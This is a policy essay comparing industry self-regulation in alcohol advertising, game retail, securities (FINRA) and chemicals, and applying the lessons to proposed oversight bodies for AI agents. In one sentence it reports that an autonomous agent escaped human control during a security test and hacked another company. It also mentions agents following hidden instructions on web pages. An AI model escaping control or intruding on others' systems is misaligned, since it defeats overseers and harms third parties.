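Alcohol producers in many countries have codes that restrict what their advertisements may contain and how many young people may see them. Outsiders can check the content because the advertisements are public. When Thomas Babor and colleagues tested American beer advertisements against the Beer Institute's code in 2013, the most common violations were appealing to young people and linking beer with social success and sexual attractiveness, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies. The researchers thought violations would stay common unless the industry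 let trained panels, including public health experts, rate advertisements by a standard procedure.

Noel, Babor and Robaina's *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (2016) reviewed published research on the content of advertisements and who saw them, and found that young people's exposure was widespread. According to EUCAM's *Current self-regulatory systems governing alcohol marketing don't protect vulnerable people* (2016), they concluded that the codes were not protecting the people they were meant to protect.

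A separate review by Noel and Babor (2016) found that industry panels upheld few complaints about alcohol advertisements that raters had already judged to violate the code. Noel and Babor blamed conflicts of interest and weak procedures in most of the industry's schemes. In Australia, for instance, trade groups for brewers, distillers and winemakers funded the complaints scheme and supplied most of its management committee, although two health academics sat on the panel that decided cases.

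Some of the disagreement may have been honest. Whether an advertisement appeals to young people is a matter of judgement, and public health researchers may judge more strictly than most viewers would. But a vague rule gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it, and in these schemes that was usually a body the advertisers paid for. Noel argues that a record of repeated breaches could still help legislators justify restrictions on alcohol marketing that would survive a constitutional challenge in the United States.

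### Video games

Defenders of industry codes can point to American video game ratings. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), an industry body, gives an M rating to games suitable for people aged 17 and over. Shops agreed not to sell these games to younger customers, and from 2000 the FTC tested whether they complied by sending unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy one.

| Survey | Share of children who could buy an M-rated game |
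|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2007 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The figures through 2005 come from an FTC release, and the 2005 survey covered 406 stores. The next two figures come from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*, the 2009 figure from a report to Congress (FTC, 2009), and the last two from the FTC's 2012 survey.

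Finding a breach required no interpretation, unlike deciding whether a beer advertisement appeals to teenagers. A 14-year-old either left the shop with the game or did not, so a retailer could not dispute its score by arguing about what the rule meant.

The code also depended on shops that could refuse a sale. They were separate companies from the game publishers, and a refusal cost them one purchase, which the child's parent might make later anyway. Large chains complied much more often. In 2005, national sellers sold M-rated games to 35 percent of the children who tried to buy them, compared with 63 percent for local and regional sellers. A chain can train all its cashiers at once and has a better-known name to protect.

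Most unusually, a public agency, the FTC, measured the failures and published them. According to *FTC Survey*, from the retailers' own trade body, the Entertainment Merchants Association, the industry was "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results. The FTC also named the chains, and its 2009 report singled out Toys "R" Us, which sold M-rated games to 44 percent of the children who tried to buy them. Once a retailer's own score is published, it no longer shares the industry's reputation and cannot free ride on other retailers' good behaviour.

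The FTC's figures probably helped keep the industry's own checks honest, because an industry body has little to gain from inflating a result when it knows a public agency will soon repeat the test. The ESRB ran secret-shopper surveys with the same surveyors the FTC used, and in November 2007 it found that shops followed their policies 76 percent of the time, according to Kotaku. The FTC reported 80 percent a few months later.

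Publicity alone was not enough, though. The FTC also tested music shops, and in 2009, 72 percent of the children who tried could still buy CDs labelled for explicit content. By 2012 that had fallen to 47 percent, still far above the rate for games. Target refused all 37 attempts to buy an M-rated game in 2012 but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the children who tried, so its record on games was not simply the result of becoming a more responsible retailer. Game shops belonging to the ESRB's retail council faced two secret-shopper audits a year, which may explain part of the difference.

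Legislators also paid a lot of attention to games. In 2008 two members of the House proposed a $5,000 fine for shops that broke the ratings. Fear of such laws may have driven some of the improvement, but it does not explain all of it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children, which made similar laws much harder to pass. The following year, shops still refused the sale 87 percent of the time.

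The FTC's surveys show that thousands of shops changed what they did at the till, which is more than anyone has shown for the privacy seals or the alcohol codes. The surveys did not test whether the ESRB had rated the games correctly or whether fewer children played them, and a child turned away by a cashier could still ask an older brother to buy the game.

### A good reputation as a motive

An industry code can serve its members' image and also improve their conduct, though critics sometimes treat proof of the first as proof that the code does nothing else. A firm that wants a good name will improve its conduct if that is the easiest way to get one. The game retailers wanted to look responsible, and it became harder for children to buy from them because a large retailer could get a good score from the FTC only by refusing to sell. TRUSTe's members, by contrast, could get the seal without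 changing much.

These cases also cannot show how often industry codes fail. Researchers and journalists pay most attention to a code after a scandal or a disaster and have little to write about when a code prevents accidents, so the famous examples will include too many failures. But many useless codes probably escape notice too, and defenders choose their favourite example as carefully as critics do. Studies that follow members and non-members of a code over several years are a fairer test, and the best known concern the chemical industry.

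The comparison suggests that an association's choice of norms matters a great deal for AI agents. A tester can give an agent a shopping task and see whether it asks before it pays, much as the FTC sent teenagers into shops. A public agency could repeat this test every few months and publish each vendor's score. A rule that vendors must take "reasonable steps" against hidden instructions on web pages would be closer to the alcohol codes, because vendors and critics could argue about nearly every case. Unlike a game shop, an agent vendor would also be restraining its own product, so it could lose customers and not just a single sale.

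### The critics of AI self-regulation in 2026

Public criticism of self-regulation in AI grew sharply after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had escaped human control during a security test and hacked into another company. In September, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that "No one thinks self-regulation is enough." He wanted politicians and law enforcement to help decide on safeguards and monitoring, which he said had to be "a required thing", according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that his open letter to the new Congress on 4 December asked for a law requiring companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and for federal regulators with the power to enforce restrictions.

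Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, made the point more bluntly in Amsterdam the same September. He said that "this idea that you can carry on marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years "ain't going to happen" (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, though not necessarily tests before release. Clegg is not generally keen on regulation. He called the European Union's AI Act "a dog's dinner", and a month later he dismissed technology leaders' direst warnings about AI as "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). His case for common standards was mainly political. He saw the many cancelled American data centre projects as a public revolt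 against AI, which he expected to get worse without such standards.

On *The Daily Show* in October, the comedian Jon Stewart attacked the voluntary accord between the White House and the AI companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026). President Trump and other opponents of new rules say restrictions would give China the lead in AI, and Trump has called the demands for legislation a "hoax". So Gates was wrong that nobody thinks self-regulation is enough, or at least wrong that everyone thinks law would be better.

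Gates and Clegg argue that self-regulation is too weak or cannot last. Neither goes as far as the older critics, who think a code can leave the public worse off by making bad firms look good. The AI companies' behaviour only partly fits that view. According to Stan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted their standards body to have federal oversight, and planned one without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Companies interested only in appearances would have had less reason to ask for a supervisor, unless they expected a lenient one. Reports of the current plan mention standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but not what the body could do to a member that broke them.

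## The case for an association answerable to a public regulator

Many people who distrust industry codes also doubt that a government agency could hire enough experts, or change its rules fast enough, to regulate alone. They would let the industry fund and do the daily work of writing rules and inspecting firms, but the law would require every firm to join. A public agency could reject the industry body's rules, overturn its decisions and act when it failed to. The nuclear operators had something close to this, partly by luck, because their insurer made INPO membership almost indispensable and the NRC could shut a plant. Supporters of this middle position want legislators to create such conditions deliberately.

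In the earlier model, compulsory membership raises V, the value of membership. If the law allows only members to sell agents, an expelled vendor loses its whole business. Compulsory membership does not by itself raise p, the chance that anyone notices a breach.

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed this arrangement for AI in April 2026, two months before Google adopted a similar one. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers, so each company cuts its testing even if all of them would prefer to test more. A rule that binds them all removes the disadvantage. Rivals who agreed on such a rule in private might break antitrust law, but Congress can exempt a body it sets up and puts under supervision.

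### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

American brokers have worked under this kind of system for most of a century. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to the many dealers who traded outside the exchanges, allowing them to form an association, register it with the SEC and discipline its members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, said of the exchanges that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as quoted in an August 2026 Cato Institute essay.

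Dealers did not have to join NASD at first. But the Act let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so non-members had to trade on the same terms as the general public. This made NASD membership valuable long before 1983, when Congress required nearly every brokerage that dealt with the public to join. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

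Congress also gave the SEC more power in 1975 to approve the bodies' rules, rewrite them and enforce the law directly, after experience had exposed gaps in self-regulation. A scandal broke in 1994 when two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used the odd eighths for many leading stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. NASD owned the market and policed its dealers, but it had not stopped the practice. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public.

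### How FINRA works

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. People who sell securities must also register, so FINRA can punish individuals as well as firms. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

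Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change during that time. A full rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, though it rarely does.

FINRA's staff monitor members, examine their operations and investigate suspected breaches. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspensions and permanent bars. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), expulsion effectively shuts a firm out of the American securities markets.

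FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists the penalties for each year from 2020 to 2024. The money column combines fines with disgorgement, the improper profits that offenders had to give up.

| Year | Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | Firms suspended | Firms expelled | People suspended | People barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.7 | 2 | 2 | 375 | 246 |
| 2021 | 97.9 | 3 | 1 | 386 | 269 |
| 2022 | 64.4 | 3 | 7 | 328 | 227 |
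| 2023 | 103.2 | 4 | 5 | 257 | 178 |
| 2024 | 75.6 | 4 | 4 | 354 | 182 |

FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts fines alone at $74.2 million for that year. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* cites an analysis that counted ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, down from 15 in 2024. Orders to repay customers fell by 35 percent to about $15 million.

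FINRA punishes its members far more often than TRUSTe or the alcohol panels did. But it expelled only about one firm in 800 in 2024, and its 2025 fines would have averaged less than $25,000 per firm even if firms had paid all of them. These figures can't show whether FINRA is too lenient. Few expulsions could mean that the threat works, that examiners miss a lot, or that failing firms close before FINRA expels them. Executives at small brokerages have complained for years that FINRA picks on firms that can't afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026).

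### Offenders who stay in the business

Independent evidence on misconduct is more useful than FINRA's own count of its penalties. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, using FINRA's public records, which include settled customer complaints, sanctions and dismissals for cause. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

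About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Roughly seven in ten offenders were therefore still advising a year later. Those who were rehired tended to join firms with worse records than their old employers. The compulsory system still had a form of adverse selection, because some firms specialised in hiring people whom more careful firms had dismissed.

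A settlement does not prove that an adviser did anything wrong. The study also had no unregulated advisers for comparison, so it cannot show how much misconduct FINRA prevents. It does show that FINRA had the names of likely repeat offenders and let most of them carry on. But the economists could do the study only because FINRA makes advisers' records public. Nobody could do the same for AI agents, because most vendors publish very little about safety.

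*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects similar complaints about firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. In the model, p × s is still smaller than c for those firms, although FINRA could in theory set s much higher. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises lawyers in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it.

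### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until his arrest in December 2008. His brokerage was a member of FINRA, which inspected it regularly. But the fraud was in the firm's investment advisory business, and FINRA had authority over brokers, not investment advisers. The SEC could examine both. It had received several detailed warnings and investigated more than once without finding the fraud.

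Allen Stanford's American brokerage, also a member, sold about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from Stanford's own bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that at least five sources had given credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted that certificates from a foreign bank were securities, and if they were not, FINRA had no authority over them. The SEC again did no better. Its inspector general reported in 2010 that examiners in the Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997, but the SEC did not stop it until 2009.

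These failures are a serious problem for the middle position, which relies on the public agency to act when the industry body doesn't. The SEC had the legal power to stop both men, and at least some of its staff had good reason to investigate further. Having two regulators can also create a gap, because each may think a difficult product is the other's responsibility. Thomas replies that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas an AI body would supervise perhaps a dozen companies. That is plausible for frontier developers, but much less so for the hundreds of vendors that build agents on their models.

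### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Putting the industry body under a public agency serves a legal purpose as well as a practical one. Congress cannot give a private group coercive power and leave it unsupervised, and critics of FINRA think Congress has come too close to doing so. In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine argued that FINRA acts like a government agency without following the constitutional rules for appointing and removing public officials.

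FINRA later tried to expel Alpine through a faster procedure. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred it from doing so before the SEC had reviewed the case. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) calls the ruling narrow because the majority did not decide whether FINRA's officials need a constitutional appointment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. FINRA then proposed changing its rules on fast expulsions to comply with the appeals court's ruling, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*.

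In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims against FINRA, finding that FINRA was a private body under sufficient SEC oversight, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The eighth claim was that firms facing penalties have a right to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell lacked jurisdiction over it and that the firms would have to take it directly to an appeals court. Alpine planned to appeal. In a similar case, *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a pro-business legal group, asked the D.C. Circuit in July to void FINRA penalties, arguing that no constitutional officeholder had appointed the hearing officers.

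The courts have therefore let FINRA keep operating but slowed its most severe penalty. The Cato Institute essay argues that this creates a dilemma for AI, because a weakly supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, while strong supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The dilemma may be less severe than the essay suggests, since the essay also proposes that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a company may keep a model on the market, with extra safeguards, while it appeals. Such rules would matter a great deal for agents, which can do a lot of damage in the months that an ordinary appeal takes.

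### The plan of July 2026

AI companies began to want a supervisor after the government started supervising them without clear rules. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request. Both companies objected that the measures were excessive. Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it.

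Under Hassabis's version, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, testing could become compulsory for any model sold in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to Kahn, and even the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. WLF (2026) described the Republican senator Dave McCormick as warming to it.

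Opponents objected for different reasons. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory, with independent audits. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that self-regulation was "not viable" and would necessarily create conflicts of interest. Some conservatives had wanted to abolish FINRA. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the publication ran an article a year earlier calling such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but concludes that one might suit AI because the technology changes faster than federal rules.

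By late August officials had circulated a draft executive order but then stopped making progress on it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan reported that the order lacked support within the administration, but it is less clear who opposed it. An argument in May over an earlier order is at most a clue. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, Sacks worried then that voluntary reviews of models might one day become mandatory. Hassabis's plan openly allowed for that, but Sacks spoke well of the plan in July.

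On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that two weeks later the administration announced a different executive order and a voluntary accord, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later planned their own standards body.

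Signing the August draft might not have created a real equivalent of FINRA. Thomas thinks only Congress can make membership compulsory, give the rules the force of law and protect members from antitrust claims. In the meantime, a president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and have the government buy only from companies that comply. That would raise V for a vendor with large federal contracts but hardly change it for one that sells shopping agents to the public.

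### Who writes the rules and who pays

Three writers for the Council on Foreign Relations thought in July that a FINRA-style body could work, but that its independence would depend on details the proposals had left out. FINRA's public governors outnumber those from the industry, but public governors can also develop conflicts of interest, and a board's priorities can gradually diverge from the public's. The writers would therefore not rely on the board alone. They would give the testing to organisations such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. They want no AI company money to fund the safety specifications, but they don't say who would pay for them.

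They also want access to models written into the same multi-year agreements as the companies' funding, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. At present each company decides what outside testers may see, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The access should cover models that a company uses only internally. But a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and its tests could uncover dangerous capabilities that the government would want to keep secret. The proposal would therefore settle in advance which findings the body publishes, which go only to the company and which become classified. It would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and it aims to make evaluation a career in its own right, so that testers do not treat it as a route to a job at the companies they test.

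They are most cautious about the tests themselves. The science of testing advanced models is immature, and a certificate for one version means little after the next update. They would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and state that early results are provisional. This approach suits agents, which change often, but a vendor can have excellent monitoring and still ignore the findings.

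Thomas is more willing to let the industry take part. Staff on loan from developers would help draft the rules, and developers would elect a minority of the board. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to cut its budget. To keep the board from stopping at one weak set of rules, the supervising agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the board's was inadequate. This is probably the most useful part of the design, because it attaches a deadline to the threat of government intervention that Douglas described.

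Thomas would require developers to join if they maintain a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level only a handful of models have reached. A vendor such as HubSpot, which builds on another company's model, would presumably not have to join, so its agents could go without oversight, much as Stanford's certificates did.

### Two arguments against relying on such a body

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation but argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) that it can never be the whole. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The institute's Elizabeth Wilkins goes further in *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), rejecting industry self-regulation as the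 answer to AI's risks and calling for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

Thomas answers the worry about established companies by arguing that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of following safety rules will hardly keep a new competitor out. That is fair for frontier developers but much weaker for agent vendors, because a small team can build an agent on someone else's model for very little. If the largest sellers wrote the rules for everyone, expensive audits could remove a lot of their competition. Steele's objection therefore becomes more serious if the body covers the vendors that Thomas's threshold leaves out.

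Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to the public agency instead. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the leaders of almost any federal agency at will. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) concludes that any AI regulator would answer to the White House. By September, according to Gadinis, the Treasury's plan had the body reporting to a Treasury official, not to the SEC as Bloomberg had described in July. Thomas argues from the same ruling that if agencies are no longer independent, the private body's board becomes more valuable, because the president cannot remove its members.

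Gadinis proposes independent standard-setters and auditors instead of an agency. AI companies already publish safety frameworks and let some outsiders test their models, but nobody independent checks that they follow their own procedures. The proposal is modelled on accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and they ran it for a quarter of a century. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had left their firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

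This would keep a president away from individual decisions about models, which is an advantage over an agency. But public regulators did more in accounting than Gadinis's argument suggests. The club reformed because it wanted something from the SEC, and its standards matter because governments make companies use them. An AI standards board would need a similar source of pressure, or a vendor that failed its audit could keep selling. Good standards also did not guarantee good audits. Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditors approved its accounts, and the following year Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a new board that answers to the SEC.

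## Did members of an industry code become safer? The chemical industry

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, is the best-measured code that any trade association has run. INPO has no non-members to compare its members with, but most American chemical companies never joined the association behind Responsible Care. Since 1987, members' and non-members' plants have had to report to the federal government how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Members assessed themselves at first, but from 2005 they had to pass an outside audit. Researchers can therefore check whether members did better than similar companies, and whether the audits made a difference.

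### Over a hundred practices and no inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The industry's reputation had not recovered from Bhopal. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

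The association made the code a condition of membership. In the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. The code contained ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to how customers handled chemicals. It required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no targets for results. For example, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide how large the reduction would be. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

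Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox studied it. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It preferred to hold meetings where leading companies could identify the slow ones and offer them help.

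In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested whether members kept their promises by telephoning 192 of their plants and asking nine questions about policies that the code obliged them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine questions. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews in which people from other chemical companies examined a company's management systems, but not its emissions or legal compliance. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

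### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the plants. Some chemicals can do much more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity, using the size of spill at which federal law requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

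Next they estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by less than 2. The code could therefore have helped non-members more than members. King and Lenox suggest that it may have turned campaigners' attention towards non-members. The code also called for members to audit and train their suppliers and customers, some of which were presumably non-members. If the code helped in these ways, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

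The evidence that members did worse is not very strong. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between companies. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test relied on only the companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not helped than that it had done harm.

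### Who joins a code

Companies that joined the code were already larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than other companies of their size in the same branch of the industry. A simple comparison of members and non-members therefore can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of whatever led companies to join. This problem, called self-selection, affects nearly every attempt to measure what a voluntary code achieves.

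Self-selection can make the code look worse or better than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that some companies may join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want to learn from others. Their poor results would make the code look less effective. Other companies may join for the publicity when they already planned to clean up, so the code would appear to cause improvements that would have happened anyway.

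To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Economists call these instrumental variables. Suppose that local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow will have to cut that pollution whether it joins or not, so promising to cut pollution now costs it less, and it becomes more likely to join. If it does, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no power. This method doesn't work for companies with a single plant, so for those they relied on facts such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

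The final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the code. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so joining cancelled out about four years of normal progress. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 percent, so faster growth among members is unlikely to explain the increase.

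The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey affects the plant in Louisiana only through membership. But Dow's engineers might learn something in New Jersey that helps them cut pollution in Louisiana. The estimate would then count that reduction as an effect of the code, and the code's true effect would be even worse than estimated. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana to satisfy New Jersey's regulators, the estimate would count the added pollution as an effect of the code and make the code look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on their instruments, but such checks can't completely rule out either possibility.

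A code with no penalties could plausibly make pollution worse. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, so campaigners and customers find it harder to single out the worst. A company under less pressure may spend less on pollution control. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* provides some evidence that the code did protect reputations. It found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, then less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

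### Fewer accidents, but how many fewer?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much better result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, because employers must report those to the federal workplace safety agency. It covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001, which had 304 such accidents.

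Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But member companies might have had even more if they had stayed outside the code. To estimate this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic releases that fell under strict federal air rules. A company with a high share had to cut pollution anyway, so it gave up little by joining. The air rules should not have affected accidents directly, because equipment that cleans exhaust air does not prevent falls or burst tanks.

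On this estimate, the code prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. That would be a large effect for a code with no inspectors, and there are several reasons to doubt it. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers prefer. When the two economists matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

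Some of the estimates also contradict each other. According to the model, without the code, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds a year for every 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the code. The second figure should not be larger than the first, because it covers only some of the same accidents. The economists estimated the two figures separately from a small number of accidents, so some inconsistency is not surprising, but it suggests that neither figure is precise. The code may well have reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

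Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the code worked by getting the attention of senior managers. Chief executives had to sign the yearly report and attend quarterly regional meetings, where their peers pressed those who were falling behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety, which may have revealed problems before they hurt anyone. The peer pressure was a milder version of the embarrassment that INPO used, without the inspectors or the grades.

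### Outside auditors arrive in 2005

By 2002 the code required little beyond what the law already did. An early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the code's original activities by then, up from 13 percent in 1988. Outsiders had lost interest in the code, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it.

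The association responded by making certification by an independent auditor compulsory from 2005. Auditors visited each member's headquarters and some of its plants. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting goals, pursuing them and reviewing its progress, but they did not certify that its emissions were below any particular level.

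This change let researchers use difference-in-differences, the method Hausman used on the reactors that changed owners, to compare members with non-members before and after 2005. Anything that affected the whole industry equally, such as a new law or a recession, should cancel out. Self-selection is also less of a problem, because members had joined the code before they knew it would involve an audit.

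The finished study, published under nearly the same title as the draft, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna 2019). It found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, and the result was the same under several sets of assumptions. Li and colleagues (2014) had written that certification cut members' pollution, but they relied on a preliminary result that did not hold up.

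The 2013 draft shows how easily a comparison of averages can exaggerate members' progress. After certification began, the average member plant's releases to the air fell by 70,000 pounds a year, from about 190,000 to 120,000. The average non-member plant's fell by only 18,000, from about 98,000 to 80,000. But a few very large plants dominate these averages. Over the whole period, the average member plant released about 162,000 pounds a year, while the median member plant released less than 16,000. Vidovic and colleagues also compared proportional changes, so that each plant counted equally. By that measure, emissions fell by roughly 46 percent at members' plants and 50 percent at non-members', a difference that was not statistically significant.

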